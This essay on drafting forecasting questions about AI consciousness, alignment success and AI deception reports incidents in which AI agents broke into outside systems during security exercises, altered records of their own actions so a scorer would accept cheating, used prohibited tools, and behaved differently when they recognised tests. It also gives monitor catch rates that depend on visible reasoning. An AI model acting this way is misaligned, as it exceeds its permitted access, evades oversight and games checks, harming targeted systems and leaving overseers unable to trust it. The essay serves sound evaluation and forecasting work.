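Suppose the target proposition is that at least one AI system has subjective experience before 2035. The best-known checklist comes from Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues, who published 14 indicators of consciousness in 2023 and returned to the method in a journal article in 2025. They drew most of the indicators from scientific theories of human consciousness. The four from global workspace theory are specialised modules that work in parallel, a limited-capacity workspace, the broadcast of its contents to all the modules, and attention that shifts with the state of the system. Other indicators concern feedback within perception, monitoring of one's own mental states, a model of one's own attention, prediction, agency and having a body. The indicators describe how a system works, so a chatbot can't satisfy them just by talking about its feelings.

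A first draft might simply count them:

> Will any AI system have at least eight of the 14 indicators of consciousness by the end of 2034?

The count combines indicators from rival theories. The indicators fall into six groups, and a system could have eight of them while lacking at least one from every group. A system with all four workspace indicators and no others would score only four, although some supporters of workspace theory would consider it conscious.

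The draft also depends on whether anyone chooses to build such a system. Butlin, Long and colleagues concluded in 2023 that no AI system was then conscious, but they saw no obvious technical barrier to building one that had the indicators. A laboratory could build one as a demonstration.

Even a perfect score might not tell us whether the machine was conscious. McClelland (2024), in *Agnosticism About Artificial Consciousness*, imagines a "Challenger-AI" that has every indicator on the list but works on the same principles as today's AI. The argument that we could not reach a verdict on it has two steps:

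1. Nobody has a deep explanation of consciousness, meaning one that accounts for why a mental state is conscious at all. Global workspace theory can explain why someone watching a basketball game notices a player and misses a person in a gorilla suit, since only information about the player reached the workspace. It doesn't explain why reaching the workspace should feel like anything.
2. Without a deep explanation, evidence from living things can't be extended to machines. Studies of people suggest that broadcasting accompanies consciousness in people, and we can cautiously extend this to animals with similar brains. But the same studies fit two possibilities equally well. Broadcasting may be enough for consciousness anywhere, or only in a living body.

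McClelland thinks there is no real evidence for or against a conscious Challenger-AI, which is different from thinking the evidence is evenly balanced. A forecast of 50% would therefore misrepresent agnosticism as much as a forecast of 90% would.

A forecaster could object that she still has to choose a number. If she gives some weight to the view that the right software is enough for consciousness, she must give some weight to the Challenger-AI being conscious. This is a fair point about betting, but most of McClelland's argument still holds, because her number would come from her opinion of the theory and not from anything she had learned about the machine.

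Suppose she thinks it 30% likely that the 14 indicators are enough for consciousness, and assumes that otherwise no machine will be conscious. She also sees a 70% chance that somebody will build a system with all 14, so she should forecast 70% on the indicator question. Her probability of a conscious machine is 0.3 × 0.7 = 21%. If somebody builds the system, that rises to 30%, and examining the system more closely can't raise it further. A colleague who gives the theory 80% would also forecast 70% on the indicators, but would put the chance of a conscious machine at 56%. The indicator forecast is about engineering, and turning it into a forecast about consciousness requires choosing a theory.

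A better draft keeps engineering, opinion and politics apart:

The first question is about indicators. On 1 January 2033 the organiser will list the five AI systems with the most users. By the end of 2034, will at least two of three named computer scientists find that one of the five has all four workspace indicators? The possible answers are "yes", "no" and "the available documents do not show". The second question is about expert opinion. In late 2034, what median probability will people who belonged to a named scientific association on 1 January 2033 give to the most widely used of those systems having subjective experience? Respondents may instead answer "nobody can know", and the organiser will publish how many do. The question is void if fewer than 200 people reply. The third question is about legal recognition. By the end of 2034, will the national legislature of a G20 country pass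 a law that restricts how people may treat an AI system, for the system's own sake? If none does, the answer is "no".

The first question covers only widely used systems, so a laboratory demonstration would not count. The question needs a third possible answer besides "yes" and "no" because developers often keep their designs secret. If secrecy counted as "no", a forecast of 10% could mean that few systems have a workspace or that few companies publish their designs.

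The other two questions can use simpler rules. Voiding the question about the survey if too few people reply should cause little bias, since the number of replies probably has little to do with whether a machine is conscious. The question about the law can safely default to "No" because legislatures publish the laws they pass.

The revised wording also closes some loopholes. Campaigners can't sway the survey by joining the association just before it, because the organiser has fixed the membership date. A law that lets accident victims sue an AI system, as they can sue a company, would not count, because it would not be for the system's sake. A moratorium on trying to create conscious machines, which a 2018 report for the European Parliament proposed, would not count either. It would show that legislators took the possibility seriously, but it would also make conscious machines less likely.

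All three questions could resolve in favour of consciousness without answering McClelland. Engineers would have built the workspace, experts who already accepted the theory would have raised their probabilities, and legislators might have acted as a precaution. Together, the questions are still more useful than the count, because a reader who sees 60% for the indicators and 5% for the law won't mistake either number for the chance that a machine is conscious.

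### Alignment success

People who ask whether alignment will succeed often have different outcomes in mind. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith offers one of the clearest definitions in an essay series called *How do we solve the alignment problem?* It concerns superintelligent agents, meaning AI systems that pursue goals and are far better than any human expert at almost every mental task. Failure means that "rogue" AIs, which seek power in ways that neither their users nor their designers intended, become the dominant actors on the planet. Carlsmith divides the alternatives to failure into three:

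| Outcome | Has anyone built superintelligent agents? | Can people safely use their main abilities? |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding the problem | No | There are none to use |
| Handling the problem | Yes | Only for some tasks or under tight restrictions |
| Solving the problem | Yes | Yes, and people have access to the main benefits |

Even "solving" is a modest standard here, because it doesn't require that the methods work on still more capable systems or that careful developers can keep up with reckless ones. One laboratory could solve the problem shortly before another loses control of its own AI.

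A public dispute in early 2026 over whether alignment is solved shows how easily people can talk past one another. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso had left an AI safety job because current methods seemed good enough. Garriga-Alonso argues that developers can fail many times and learn from it, since no single new model will gain a decisive advantage. David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 5–8%, down from 40–50%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, said researchers were still working "on easy mode" because their models were not yet superhuman.

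A forecaster could accept both Dalrymple's estimate and Leike's remark, because Dalrymple was estimating the risk of extinction and Leike was describing which systems researchers had tested. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom Transformer also quotes, wants AI to be "millions of times safer", so he would not call alignment solved at a 5% risk of extinction. The word "superhuman" also needs a definition, since a system can surpass nearly every mathematician and still be worse than people at other work.

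Many writers would try to avoid these disputes by asking about something everyone could see:

> Will the world get through 2035 without an AI catastrophe?

This question has a clear answer in most cases, but a "yes" is poor evidence of alignment. The table shows how a forecaster might divide up the possibilities beforehand, and what she should believe if no catastrophe occurs.

| Situation | Probability beforehand | Chance of no catastrophe | Probability afterwards |
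|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems are aligned | 30% | 99% | 33% |
| Misaligned, but too weak to do much harm | 30% | 99% | 33% |
| Misaligned and capable, but contained | 20% | 95% | 21% |
| Misaligned, capable and uncontained | 20% | 60% | 13% |

She should forecast 90%, the average of the third column weighted by the second. If the decade passes safely, her belief in alignment rises by only three percentage points. She mostly learns that the most dangerous situation is somewhat less likely.

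Anthropic described real cases of containment and possible luck in its September 2026 post *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. Four Claude models had broken into outside computer systems during security exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to it. The exercises ran without the filters that Anthropic adds to its released models. Anthropic later found that these filters would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth. With the filters in place, the same models would have had a clean record, and observers could have mistaken containment for alignment.

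In one incident, a model recognised the name of a real company and stopped attacking it. When Anthropic reran the model from that point, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs. It might have stopped later in others, but a single good outcome was weak evidence of good behaviour.

A better draft names a system and an assessor, and tests the same behaviour many times. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, is one candidate:

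> On 1 July 2029 the organiser will name the AI system that ranks first on a specified public index. By 1 July 2030, METR will test it in an isolated environment, with the developer's filters switched off. The test will include 3,000 tasks that the system can't complete without breaking a rule, and 200 ordinary tasks that would each take an expert a month. What will METR report?
>
> - Passed: the system took no seriously harmful action and completed at least half of the ordinary tasks.
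> - Harmful: it took at least one seriously harmful action.
> - Too weak: it took no such action but completed fewer than half of the ordinary tasks.
> - Not assessed: METR did not finish the test or did not get the access it needed.

Switching off the filters prevents a system that is merely contained from being counted as aligned. The ordinary tasks exclude systems that are too weak to be dangerous and those that stay harmless by refusing to work. The 3,000 repetitions reduce the role of luck. A system that caused serious harm in one run in 1,000 would have only a 5% chance of completing all 3,000 without doing so. By the same calculation, it would take about three million runs without serious harm to support a rate below one in a million, so nobody could show by testing alone that a system meets Russell's standard.

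The choice of tasks could still decide the answer. In Anthropic's simulations of similar incidents, Claude Mythos 5.1 took a severely harmful action in 33% of runs of one hacking exercise, but it never tried to leave its permitted environment during a set of coding tasks. METR would therefore have to choose the tasks before the organiser named the system, and keep them secret so that the developer couldn't train on them.

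Secrecy won't prevent a system from noticing that it is in a test. In the hacking exercise, Mythos 5.1 acted harmfully only after correctly stating that its surroundings were simulated. It might behave better in the real world. Anthropic also warns that future models may recognise tests and behave well only during them.

Organisations already publish assessments of named systems. METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. The review has two versions, dated 11 February and 3 March, so a question settled by such a review should specify which version counts.

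A pass in 2030 would show only that one system resisted certain temptations under test, not that it was superintelligent, that its successors would behave as well, or that other laboratories were as careful. An organiser could learn more by repeating the question every year with whichever system ranked first. It would support Garriga-Alonso's optimism if leading systems kept passing as they became more capable, and Leike's warning if they began to fail once they surpassed people at most tasks.

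### Deceptive intent

The weakest draft on deception is also the most natural:

> Will an AI system intentionally deceive its developer before 2030?

A system can make a false statement without misleading anyone, and can mislead people without having that as a goal. The most serious of Anthropic's incidents, which involved Claude Mythos 5, shows why a question has to separate the three:

- False statement: the model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, when it was on the real internet.
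- Misleading behaviour: Anthropic tested whether an AI monitor would have caught the model. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could read this reasoning, and about 50% when it could not.
- Goal of misleading: Anthropic did not find evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading, or that it tried to conceal its actions.

The draft could settle either way on these facts, depending on what the judge thought "intentionally deceive" meant.

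A model's behaviour alone rarely reveals its goal, so the method in *Model Incrimination*, a paper on investigating models' motives, begins by listing possible explanations for a worrying action. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a test in which Google's Gemini 3 Pro used a tool that its instructions prohibited. The permitted tool was broken, and when researchers told the model what to do in that case, it stopped using the prohibited one. In another test, the model Kimi K2 Thinking cheated by writing the answers to practice problems into its solution. It stopped when it had to record after each turn whether it was at risk of doing this. These results suggest poor judgment more than a plan to deceive, though a careful deceiver might also stop when it noticed people were checking.

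A model may not always have a single motive. A reader commenting on *Why did my model do that* points to an experiment in which Kimi K2 Thinking opened a file containing a secret number. The model called this legitimate 80% of the time when asked in the same conversation, but never when researchers showed it the full record as an outside observer. The commenter argues that the model reasoned differently in each context rather than hiding a fixed opinion. If so, a question about what the model "really" intended may have no answer, and a question writer would do better to ask how it behaves across many reruns.

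### How two investigations judged motive

The most detailed attempts so far to judge AI motives date from August and September 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which about 700 OpenAI agents took part. METR worked with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Anthropic assessed the Claude incidents itself.

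| | METR on OpenAI's agents | Anthropic on Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | About 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files | Transcripts with reasoning, answers to follow-up questions, reruns with edited evidence, and readings of the models' internal activity |
| Could the investigators rerun the main model? | No | Yes |
| Who set the scope? | OpenAI set the dates, and the parties agreed on seven questions | Anthropic |
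| Conclusion about motive | The agents mainly wanted to learn how an automated scorer worked, and rarely tried to deceive people | The models reasoned with a bias towards continuing, and were reckless |

The OpenAI agents were working on a security test, and many had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. METR found that at least a fifth of those in its sample wanted to alter the records of their own actions so that the scorer would accept their cheating. About 7% succeeded in altering some record, though every case METR found was a small and obvious test. The agents often stated their aim outright in their reasoning, which is about as direct as evidence of intent gets. But OpenAI had never switched on the check they hoped to get past, so there was nobody for them to mislead.

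METR is more cautious about whether the agents meant to deceive people. It found only rare and fairly weak examples, such as an agent giving a malicious file an innocent description. The investigators had so much text to read that they relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also the model behind about 5% of the agents in the incident. They found it made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. They did not catch it lying but could not rule out that it had.

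An AI analysis of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time found that 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in finding solutions or other agents' records. When it had to assign each agent one main motive, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for 30%. METR says it did not have time to inspect these classifications in detail. A forecasting question about the agents' "primary motive" would have depended on a distinction that the investigators found ambiguous.

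In July, Anthropic said Claude had apparently attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. In September, after looking more closely, Anthropic withdrew this explanation and wrote that it should not have relied only on what Claude said it believed. A question on whether Claude had made an honest mistake might have been resolved "yes" in July, but by September that answer would have been wrong, or at least unsupported.

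Experiments had changed Anthropic's mind. Anthropic showed each piece of evidence from the incident in isolation to separate copies of Mythos 5, and they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly interpreted evidence as coming from real systems for only 1% of its actions. Anthropic also reran one important decision with added signs that the target was real. The share of reruns in which the model said the target was real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead about as often as before. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was live made it abandon its original route.

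These results are good evidence that the model's stated belief did not control its actions, but weaker evidence that the model was dishonest. Using tools that read the model's internal activity, Anthropic found signs of "this is real" in 19% of the actions during which the model called its surroundings simulated. Such tools can produce false explanations, and Anthropic treats the result as inconclusive. It adds that its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

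### A better question about deception

A revised draft specifies the system, the person deceived and the standard of proof:

> Before 2030, will METR publish a finding about whether a named AI system tried to make an employee of its developer believe something false about the system's own actions? METR must have read the system's unedited reasoning and rerun the system with changed instructions. Deception that someone requested or deliberately trained into the system does not count.
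>
> - Deception established: METR is at least 90% confident that the system tried to do this.
> - Innocent explanation established: METR investigated a suspected case and is at least 90% confident that the system did not try to do this.
> - Unclear: METR investigated a suspected case but is less than 90% confident either way.
> - No assessment: METR published no finding, or did not have the required access.

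The last two answers replace a void or default rule. The forecaster in the earlier example, who thought a system 50% likely to be deceptive, would put 5% on the first answer, 1% on the second and 94% on the last two together. Readers could then see that her forecast was mostly about whether decisive evidence would appear.

A writer can test a draft on past cases before publishing it. This one would have resolved as "no assessment" for both METR's investigation of the OpenAI agents, because METR could not rerun the main model, and Anthropic's assessment, because Anthropic had investigated itself. The draft would have excluded the year's two most detailed investigations. Without the requirement to rerun the system, METR's report could count, but judges would have to rely mainly on the system's own reasoning, as Anthropic did when it reached the conclusion it later withdrew.

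The draft also leaves out attempts to fool automated checks, for which METR's evidence was much stronger. This kind of deception deserves its own question, since it may become the more important case as companies hand more of their monitoring to AI.

The greatest weakness is that, even with perfect access, METR would probably answer "unclear" or never investigate if a system kept its plan out of its written reasoning and behaved the same way in every rerun.

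### Could independent assessors be the judges?

METR has the expertise to judge such questions and took no payment from OpenAI for its investigation, although it used about $400,000 in free computing credits. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR also wants companies to have the "motives" behind serious incidents investigated, ideally by independent researchers.

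The main problem is that the company under investigation controls access. OpenAI restricted the inquiry to events between 26 June and 13 July, although agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May and compromised more of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from METR's report, apart from the general terms of the investigation. The inquiry did not cover whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern. A LessWrong commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* argued that no other industry would call such a report independent, since METR depends on OpenAI's goodwill for future access. Another replied that OpenAI had twice invited the investigators back to see more data after they reported gaps.

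METR gives some support to both commenters. It states that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions without disclosure in the report, and it stands by its findings. It also acknowledges that its concern about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in affected some drafting and redaction decisions. A forecaster predicting METR's verdict would need to take this concern into account.

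Anthropic has agreed to broader terms for a METR investigation of the Claude incidents. The terms cover transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, interviews in which employees may share confidential information, and an initial eight weeks that both sides can agree to extend. The OpenAI investigators had six days on site.

Before forecasting opens, an organiser who wants to use METR as a named judge should ask it to agree to publish a probability, since it does not write its reports as yes-or-no verdicts, and to list any access it requested and did not get. The agreement should also bar METR's staff from betting on the question and require METR to analyse the evidence with AI systems from more than one developer, so that no system is the only one reviewing its own conduct.

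The organiser could also name a second assessor that doesn't depend on the same company for access, and publish both probabilities. Companies would probably still admit assessors more readily when they expected a favourable verdict, so forecasters should give a separate probability that the assessor will get the access it needs.
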